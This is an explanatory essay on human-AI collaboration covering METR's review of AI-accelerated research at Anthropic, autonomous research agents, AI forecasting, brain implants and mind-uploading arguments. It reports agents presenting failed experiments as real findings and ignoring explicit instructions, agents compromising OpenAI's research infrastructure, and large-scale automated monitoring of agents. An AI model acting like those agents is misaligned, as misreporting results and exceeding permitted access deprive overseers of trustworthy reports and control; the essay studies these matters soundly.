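METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced the best independent figures after examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

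In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate of AI's benefits, saying they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The figures for Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to what the company is trying to achieve. Employees feel about 12 times as productive and ship eight times as much code, while the models improve about twice as fast.

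METR found that people were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, Anthropic's research is currently a case of complementarity, because people with AI progress faster than they did with weaker AI, and AI alone couldn't replace them. This evidence comes from real work at a much larger scale than any of the experiments on diagnosis, though not from a controlled comparison.

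Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The benchmarks also use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But it suspected that automation was further along than Anthropic had judged, and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

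### Two research questions for agents working alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are still needed by having an AI agent do research without them. They gave the agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the answers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

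The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started well, with ideas close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented the failures as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit.

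In these two cases, AI could already do a good part of the judging of research. Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the agents to get regular reviews from other AI systems, and over dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that the human authors raised later. The agents failed at deciding what to do about the bad reviews. They added caveats to the findings they already had, when they needed to start again with a better design.

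The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and have released the reviews and other materials so that other experts can judge for themselves. The agents had only six days for work that had taken people months, but both stopped with hours to spare and more than half of their credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Opus 4.8, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are still a very small sample, and both companies have since released newer models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of these.

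Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. The company Sakana submitted three to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A major language-research conference accepted a paper by a system from another company, Intology, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons for discounting such successes: a company can submit many papers and publicise only those accepted, and reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process were repeated.

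AI agents do much better at research tasks when a computer can score the results. They have already beaten expert researchers at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. People may have little left to do in that kind of research after choosing what to measure.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents alone, so their study doesn't show how much human help the agents would have needed. If an experienced researcher had spent half an hour a day telling them to abandon weak designs, the papers might have been much better. Their quality would then have depended on human help, even though it made up a tiny share of the hours worked.

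### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

Forecasting is closer to the kind of research that a computer can score, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which people and AI systems estimate probabilities for the same questions. In February 2026, it announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

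In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning program, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions covered developments over about four months, such as changes in the price of oil, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

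Stronger evidence comes from ForecastBench, an evolving set of questions run by the independent Forecasting Research Institute. In July the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI and skilled human forecasters, and concluded that AI had probably caught up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, treats the tournament wins as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

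Top forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the Cup's "human" entries were probably hybrids, like those in freestyle chess. Liang's program, working alone, beat them all, which is modest evidence that the best AI can beat good hybrids. The Cup didn't also score the program with a human partner, so it doesn't show whether the program would have done even better that way.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a partner of equal ability would help. Suppose a person gives an event a 60% chance, an AI gives it 80%, and it happens. If the score is the squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, the person gets 0.16 and the AI 0.04, which averages 0.10. A forecast halfway between them, 70%, gets 0.09. For any two forecasts p and q and an outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if not):

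((p + q)/2 − o)² = ½[(p − o)² + (q − o)²] − ¼(p − q)²

The last term is the accuracy gained from disagreement. If the person and the AI are equally accurate over many questions, the average of their forecasts will be more accurate than either one's unless they always agree. So if AI has only matched the best people, as on ForecastBench, adding those people's forecasts should still improve accuracy. The improvement may not be worth the money and time, though. A forecast from human superforecasters (people with an exceptional record) can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Adding a second AI that makes different mistakes would improve accuracy as much for far less money, and some of the best systems already combine models from several companies.

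People may still have a larger advantage on some kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts, like how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there think AI is still behind the top superforecasters and are working on a new test. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment also has an advantage on questions about events years away, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously because good AI forecasters are too new.

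*Tetlock Among the Machines* explains why its author now puts less weight on human judgment in forecasting. He had valued it more because people learn from experience how things tend to turn out, and AI lacks much of that knowledge. But he came to think that forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it has less need of this shortcut. If he is right, part of what looked like a special human strength was a way to save time.

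### Choosing problems, judging results and taking responsibility

None of these measures has levelled off in a way that suggests a lasting human share, but the records are short. Anthropic's index covers only six months. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Evidence about which jobs people still have is more useful.

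People still choose most of the problems. OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities, much as Licklider expected people to set the goals, and people supplied the questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In forecasting, however, Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions as well as answer them. He didn't claim that they pick the questions a client most needs answered, which is harder. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input, but this target isn't evidence that AI can do so.

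The shift from people to AI is further along in judging results. At the company with 802 developers, AI now reviews more of the code than people do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, far too many for people to watch. Anthropic says a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. People still decide what the monitors should look for.

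People are still responsible for work done with AI. OpenAI says its staff decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and they paused some training in the summer of 2026 after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. But a person can be responsible for work without contributing any thought to it. FutureSearch bets on a prediction market when its AI's forecasts differ from the market's odds, and the company bears the loss if a forecast is wrong. Managers who approve 300 code changes are just as accountable if they haven't read them, but they are part of a hybrid only if they have.

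## Brain implants and the plan to merge with AI

Programmers and researchers exchange text with AI through a keyboard and a screen, and these people increasingly hold up the work. Elon Musk blames the slow connection between person and machine. Vance, in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, describes visits to Neuralink, the company Musk founded in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote Musk's explanation of the company's purpose: "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." On this view, people think fast enough to work closely with AI but can't communicate their thoughts fast enough. Licklider made a similar complaint in 1960, when he called people "noisy, narrow-band devices". He worried about the cost of a fast computer waiting for a slow person, so he proposed that many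 people share one computer, whereas Musk wants to speed up how people communicate with computers.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a broader case for merging with AI in a 2017 blog post that was also called *The Merge*. He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier with phones, social media and search engines, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes his view that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to its main software.) Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should be on one team. He wrote that the merge might involve electrodes or just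 a very close friendship with a chatbot.

Shostak thinks human-machine hybrids are a brief stage on the way to fully artificial minds, while Altman hopes that becoming hybrids will keep people from being just a stage in that process.

### Neuralink and its rivals

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads with electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms, and software turns the activity there into computer commands. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed in all four limbs, received the first implant in January 2024. The company had 12 recipients by September 2025, according to Newsmax's *Musk* (2025), and 21 by January 2026.

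On the last day of 2025, Musk said that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and fully automate the surgery. By November 2026, more than 30 people had received the implant, all of them with serious medical conditions, and Neuralink had announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency approved the trial, not the implant, which is still experimental.

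Other companies are looking for less invasive ways to connect to the brain. Synchron places its device in a blood vessel. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It wants to connect to neurons with molecules and exchange signals by ultrasound, without putting anything in the brain tissue itself. The company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech, which also plans to read the brain by ultrasound, raised $13.5 million in October.

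Neuralink has patented a brain interface that uses living neurons, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would then grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and send signals back with light. The patent doesn't show that the device works, and the idea is probably not new, since two of the twelve inventors left to found a rival company in 2021.

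### How Zheng and Meister arrived at 10 bits a second

Musk's argument depends on thoughts forming much faster than people can type or say them. To find out how fast people think, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, collected nearly a century of measurements and estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

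Their simplest example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys would suggest, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it at about one bit per character. So the typist produces

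2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key because it doesn't affect the text.

To test whether slow fingers limit the typist, as Musk would expect, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information without having to express it at once. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which contains 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. If slow fingers were the main obstacle, people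 should take in information much faster than this.

The other estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Some of the spread comes from the method of counting. English narration is 13 bits a second if counted at one bit per character, but a study of speech in 17 languages, which counted by syllable, found 39. "Ten" is therefore a rough figure, and an implant that raised someone's rate from 10 to 40 would be a considerable improvement. That rate would still be tiny compared with a home internet connection, or with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses collect.

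Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". They suggest that because a person could have any of about a thousand different thoughts in the next second, the person feels able to have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just use a telephone.

### The speed of implants today

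Some of the best-known speeds come from studies of a single patient. Willett and colleagues (2021) decoded the attempted handwriting of a man with a paralysed hand at 90 characters a minute, with 94% of characters correct before autocorrection. In 2023 Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, but got only about 76% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Card and colleagues (2024) decoded the attempted speech of a man with ALS at about 32 words a minute and got 97.5% of words right from a vocabulary of the same size.

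Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own figures, reports that some participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. The table gives all these speeds in bits, converted as Zheng and Meister did for the typist, without accounting for errors.

| Method | People | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting, 2021 | 1 | 18 | 1.5 |
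| Attempted speech, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, 2024 | 1 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | Some of 21 | Up to 40 | Up to 3.3 |
| Expert typist | – | 120 | 10 |
| English narration | – | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink gives a higher figure for moving a cursor. It says an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, that several participants have reached this range, and that one passed 10 in his first week. These bits differ from the typist's because pointing tests measure how quickly and precisely someone hits targets on a screen. Scores also vary from test to test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the rate was only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse, and less than 0.5 with a device that needs no implant. Neuralink's figures are good evidence that some paralysed people can now point about as well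 as a mouse user, but not that they have reached the speed limit of human thought.

Implants have also become more reliable. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery, and Neuralink says the changes it then made improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company reports no serious harm from the device. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

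An implant that produces 40 words a minute is a large gain for somebody who can't move or speak, but an expert typist who switched to it from a keyboard would lose two-thirds of their speed. Current implants restore abilities that most people have, so researchers can't yet use them to test Musk's claim that a direct connection would beat healthy hands and voices.

### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). They say movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Someone recovering from a stumble processes a lot of information without deciding anything. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher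 bit rate", but that for conscious tasks he found the argument "pretty airtight". This objection doesn't help Musk much, because the plans and ideas he wants to share with AI are conscious.

He could better object that all these measurements came from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain without ever reaching the fingers, and calls its size an open question. The cube and card results are evidence against a very fast stream, but even those competitors had to remember what they saw and report it later. Jiang still doubts that the benefit would grow in proportion to the number of electrodes. A skilled cube solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next, while the spinal cord, fingers and cube determine the details of the movement. A better interface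 would carry out each choice faster, but the solver wouldn't make the next one much sooner.

Implants also raise a problem of consent at high speeds. A person may prepare several words and say only one, or prepare a movement and cancel it. An implant that read everything would pick up the rejected words and movements along with the chosen ones, so the user would have to confirm what they meant. Jiang expects this confirmation to limit the useful speed more and more as recording improves.

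Matt Angle runs Paradromics, a company that makes implants and has an obvious interest in selling fast ones. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he still accepts that the estimate undermines the idea that people are limited by their input and output, but he gives other reasons for building fast interfaces. Reading a slow signal can require detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. People also want to do more with their senses and limbs than complete tasks. A blind person could play a basketball game by hearing what was on the screen and telling a robot to shoot left or right. Each shot would need only one bit, but the game would be no fun. People might keep an implant for reasons like these even if it left them much slower than a machine.

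### How much time a faster connection can save

Even if Musk is right that implants could greatly speed up communication, the benefit depends on how much of a task is spent communicating. Suppose a task on an old computer takes 100 minutes. The person spends 2 minutes deciding what to do and 8 minutes exchanging instructions and results with the computer, and the computer works for the other 90. Even instant communication would save only 8 minutes.

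A new computer that is 100 times faster finishes its part in 0.9 minutes. The whole task now takes 10.9 minutes, only about 9 times faster than before. The exchange takes up 73% of that time, which is the bottleneck Musk complains about. An implant that made the exchange ten times faster would cut it to 0.8 minutes and the whole task to 3.7 minutes, about 27 times faster than the original.

Most of what is left is now the person's 2 minutes of deciding. In general, if c is how many times faster the exchange becomes and m is how many times faster the machine becomes, the speed-up is

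S = 1 / (0.02 + 0.08/c + 0.90/m).

S stays below 1/0.02, or 50, however large c and m get. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A machine that did every step, including the deciding, 100 times faster would finish in one minute and would not have this limit.

| Speed of the machine | No implant | Exchange 10 times faster | Instant exchange | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 9 | 27 | 34 | 100 |
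| 1,000 times faster | 10 | 35 | 48 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 10 | 36 | 50 | No limit |

Implants could well become more attractive as AI improves, because a better machine would help people with implants more than people without them. But the hybrid would fall further behind the machine working alone. Dividing the person's time among several tasks wouldn't remove the limit, because each task would still need 2 minutes of their attention.

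The comparison assumes that the machine decides as well as the person. If only one in four of the machine's attempts is good enough, and a quick test can pick out the good ones, it needs four attempts on average. Its speed-up then drops from 100 to 25, slightly less than the hybrid's 27. Without such a test, a fast machine may produce bad work sooner, as the agents of Kirgis and colleagues did with their research papers.

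The person could also make fewer decisions. If the machine took over nine-tenths of them, along with the communication they require, the person would spend only 0.2 minutes deciding and 0.8 minutes communicating. The task would then be about 52 times faster than the original. This is nearly twice the gain from the implant and needs no surgery, but the person must trust the machine with those decisions. OpenAI's researchers and the owners of large numbers of coding agents have been moving toward making fewer decisions themselves, which may reduce demand for a fast implant at work.

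An implant also probably couldn't speed up the exchange tenfold. Any of the 8 minutes spent finding the right words or understanding an answer is thinking time, which Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests electrodes won't shorten much. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

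### Bostrom's case against the implant route

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), before Neuralink existed, that implants were an unlikely route to greater-than-human intelligence. He began with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. A patient with a severe disability may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person needs a much better reason and can already get most of the benefits by using an external computer with eyes, hands and voice.

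This part of his case depends on the technology, because most of the surgical risk would disappear if Merge Labs or Bridge could use ultrasound to do what an implant does. Zheng and Meister's estimate has strengthened the other part. They recommend voice commands even for most paralysed people, since most of them can speak.

Bostrom also argued that a faster way to get information into the brain would do little good, because the eyes already deliver millions of bits a second. People spend their time working out what the information means, which uses much of the brain.

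He also doubted that people could download ideas or send them directly to one another. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing things. A device that moved a thought between brains would have to translate it, which Bostrom thought was probably as hard as building human-level AI. Decoders can now translate one person's brain activity into words, though so far mainly words the person is trying to say. Jiang gives a similar reason for doubting that anyone could install a skill. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, hearing and years of practice, so copying it into someone with different hands would not enable them to play. He does think stimulation could speed up learning.

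Bostrom's last step resembles Shostak's argument about the horse. To think much faster, a person would need to upgrade all the parts of the brain that make sense of information, which is nearly all of it. The result would amount to an artificial brain, and anyone who could build one could run it outside the body, without neurosurgery. So an ambitious implant would require human-level AI first, and a modest one may add little to what a screen can do. An implant between the two could still improve one faculty, such as memory, enough to be worthwhile. Bostrom's argument suggests that this gain would be small, but doesn't rule it out.

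### Dropping the person from the loop

When Musk suggested in 2017 that people could avoid irrelevance by merging with machines, an article in The Conversation questioned what the brain would contribute. According to the article, people might at first fill gaps for the machine, such as making decisions that depend on context, but there would be less reason to include them as the machine improved. A person might check that the machine's decisions were ethical, but this would be hard if the machine based them on more data than any brain could comprehend.

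The slow-step arithmetic strengthens this objection. Waiting 2 minutes for the person is worthwhile while the machine makes poor decisions, but it becomes harder to justify once the machine decides well, because the wait then accounts for most of the delay. A better implant makes this more obvious, since it shortens the other steps but not the person's 2 minutes.

The objection applies to implants meant for work, not to medical ones like Arbaugh's. A firm that paid for an engineer's implant to speed up design work could later stop employing the engineer, who would still have the implant.

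### Could implants extend thought?

Supporters of merging can reply that an implant might improve people's decisions as well as speed up their communication with computers, and that the arithmetic only accounts for the speed. Hyperdimensional compares AI to writing. Before people could write, they had no way to look back over a long chain of reasoning, so many thoughts were practically impossible. A closer connection with AI might likewise let people hold larger ideas in mind or notice links between them. It might also give AI access to tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't put into words.

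If so, the human step could become faster or produce better results, and the limit of 50 would no longer hold. An implant that halved decision time would raise the limit to 100. One that improved decisions might be worth having even if it saved no time, particularly in research, where choosing a good problem can matter more than a month of computing.

The comparison with writing doesn't show that any of this needs an implant, since pen and paper extended thought from outside the body. According to the essay itself, headsets, earphones or a better user interface might be enough. It is also unclear how much of the improved thinking would be the person's. A person can still judge the connections an implant suggests, but if the implant makes those judgments too, the machine is deciding, even though it is inside the person's head. Enough implants that make judgments would replace the brain rather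 than extend it.

### Control during a transition

Musk and Altman could concede that human-machine hybrids won't last and still want them for the years when machines are overtaking people. Licklider likewise valued the period in which he expected people and computers to work closely together, however long it lasted. An implant that kept people in charge while they decided what to do about AI might matter a lot, even if everyone later gave it up.

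This reply assumes that AI is hard to control because people's connection to it is slow. A person can veto an action with one bit, which a telephone can carry, but understanding the action takes longer. If a person could follow one of Anthropic's thousands of agents by reading, an implant that somehow made reading ten times faster would let them follow only ten. Reliable summaries and alarms would help more, and they work on a screen.

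An implant could even weaken human control of AI. A decoder might misread a passing thought as approval, which is another reason for the confirmation step that Jiang describes. Merge Labs wants its interface to send information into the brain as well as read from it. An AI system that could affect what its supervisor notices or wants would be harder to supervise than one used through a screen.

Implants may also arrive after AI has stopped needing people. Neuralink is only now starting the late-stage trial of a device for people with severe paralysis, and Merge Labs expects to need decades, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI may speed up work on implants, and OpenAI is already helping Merge Labs build scientific models, but the same progress would also make AI more capable without people. Healthy people could have a good interface long before AI is self-sufficient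 if that takes 50 years, as Timothy Lee forecasts, but probably not if it takes ten or fewer, as Ajeya Cotra forecasts.

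## Replacing the brain piece by piece

Bostrom thought an implant good enough to make people think much faster would amount to an artificial brain, and he took this as a reason not to bother with implants. Some writers expect the same outcome and look forward to it. They agree with Shostak that a mixture of brain and machine won't last, but they expect the person to survive as the machine part outgrows or replaces the biological part.

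### Kurzweil's growing machine share

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by the end of this century the non-biological portion of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. The brain could stay in place, but it would matter little because machines improve exponentially and brains hardly improve at all.

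If the two parts start with equal power and the machine part doubles in power every year, the brain's share of the total after t years is 1/(1 + 2ᵗ). This share falls below 0.1% after ten years, and after 80 years the machine part is about a trillion trillion times as powerful as the brain.

A brain that supplied only a tiny share of a hybrid's computing power could still make an important contribution by choosing the goals, just as a researcher who directs AI agents for half an hour a day may determine how good their work is. The mind would stop being a hybrid only when the machine part made those choices too. Kurzweil seems to think the distinction between hybrid and fully artificial minds eventually won't matter. In "Live Forever", an essay quoted in Neuhalfen's *inevitable human machine merger* (2007), he asked how a brain enhanced a trillion-fold by implants would differ from a computer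 modelled on brain scans and then extended just as far. One possible difference is that the enhanced brain grew out of a particular person, while the computer is a copy.

Kurzweil's dates look optimistic. He predicted in Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* that implants would improve people's memory and thinking in the 2020s. About three years of the decade remain, and the best-known implants instead help paralysed people type, speak or move a cursor.

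### Moravec's operation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a way to remove the brain altogether. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he wrote that moving minds into machines was his solution to "the annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake people in every area. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) first rejected two less drastic options. He argued that genetically improved people would still be made of protein and think with slow neurons, so each would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and that a human brain put into a robot body would be as limited as before.

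He proposed this operation instead:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals passing through them.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, runs it on a computer beside the patient, and adjusts it until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.
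3. The patient presses a button that makes electrodes override the tissue's signals with the program's. Switching back and forth should feel no different.
4. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts out the tissue and starts on the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the patient, who has been conscious throughout, finds they have a new body controlled by the computer.

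The button test shows that the program is accurate, but it can't show that the patient's experience is the same. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report no difference, whether or not their experience has changed.

Moravec's patient also can't think faster until the operation is over, because the program has to match the speed of the remaining tissue. Afterwards the patient can run the program a thousand times faster. If every thought passes through all the brain's parts in turn, Amdahl's law limits a partly replaced brain much as it limits a person with an implant. If a fraction r of the brain is artificial and runs 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is 1/((1 − r) + r/1,000).

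| Share of the brain replaced | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

These figures are crude because real brains do many things at once, but they suggest that most of the speed comes from replacing the last 1%. Anyone who began the process to gain speed would therefore have a strong reason to finish it. A stroke patient who wanted to repair 5% of their brain would not, and could stay a hybrid for life.

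### Chalmers's four options

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) listed four options for people in a world of superhuman machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He thought isolation, in which people have little or no contact with the machines, would cut people off from progress. If people shared a world with the machines as inferiors, their lives might seem much less significant, and the arrangement might not work because the machines would be so much faster. He allowed that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines cared about human happiness above everything else, but he would much rather be their peer. That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

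The list doesn't include a lasting hybrid. Chalmers thought that matching the machines' speed and capacity would probably require people to "dispense with our biological core entirely". If so, someone who kept half of their brain would be inferior to the machines. This may not be as bad as he thought, since most people already live happily among others who are better than them at most things.

Chalmers described a finer version of Moravec's operation. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to another. He assumed perfect imitation, which is possible only if a computer can simulate everything relevant that a neuron does.

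During this process, consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished at one step, we could divide that step into smaller ones until replacing a single neuron, or part of one, ended it. If it faded, a person might see only in black and white but sincerely insist that nothing had changed, because the new parts would produce the same behaviour as the old ones. Chalmers found both outcomes very hard to believe and concluded that consciousness would stay. People who think only biological brains are conscious have to accept one of those two outcomes.

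### The argument that Dave survives

Even if the mind at the end of the process is conscious, it might be a different person, as an identical twin would be. Chalmers argued that it would be the same person by imagining a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced every month for 100 months. Daveₙ is whoever is there after n months.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is true of every step, then Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
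3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise is hard to deny, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that at least one monthly operation ends Dave's life. Chalmers would then divide that operation into smaller steps, until the critic had to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. On that view, people might be dying without noticing, since neurons die in everyone's brain.

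A stronger objection is that survival comes in degrees. If each of 100 steps preserved 99% of whatever makes Dave who he is, and the losses accumulated, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, would be left at the end, even though no single step would have killed him. Chalmers replied that it is odd to think of survival as partial, and that nobody has explained why Dave should lose anything at each step. He added that the brain's matter changes over the years anyway, so on this view ordinary life might be gradually killing everyone.

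Kurzweil (2002), in *What Is Your Question?*, made the same comparison. He wrote that even long-lived cells such as neurons exchange their molecules within weeks, and that what persists is a pattern, like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. One weakness of the comparison is that the body replaces molecules with others of the same kind and never replaces a neuron with a silicon device. If survival depends on living tissue, a person can survive the natural replacement but not the artificial one.

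Chalmers also argued from the continuity of experience. If Dave stays conscious throughout the operation, and each moment of consciousness flows into the next, there is a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end. Chalmers considered this an extremely strong reason to think that the person at the end is Dave.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers also set out an argument that people would not survive being uploaded. In his example, a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without damaging the brain. The original, BioDave, goes home, and the copy, DigiDave, wakes up in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

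One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so Dave survives as DigiDave once BioDave is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find unacceptable. Chalmers preferred the reply that Dave splits in two and survives as both. He took this from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who proposed it for a person whose brain halves are transplanted into different bodies.

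Kurzweil also used the copying case to argue against gradual replacement. If somebody copied him and destroyed the original, he wrote, that would be the end of him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he reasoned that it must be the end of him too. But he noted that his body is always replacing itself, and he left the question open.

His argument assumes that two procedures with the same result must have the same effect on the person. But most people would say that a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers thought this was the best reply for people who accept gradual replacement but not instant copying. He hesitated about instant copying but was "reasonably confident" that a person could survive gradual replacement.

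Philosophers disagree about what a person's survival depends on. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured psychological continuity and 17% favoured a biological view. When asked about a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, 38% leaned towards saying the person survives and 31% towards saying the person dies.

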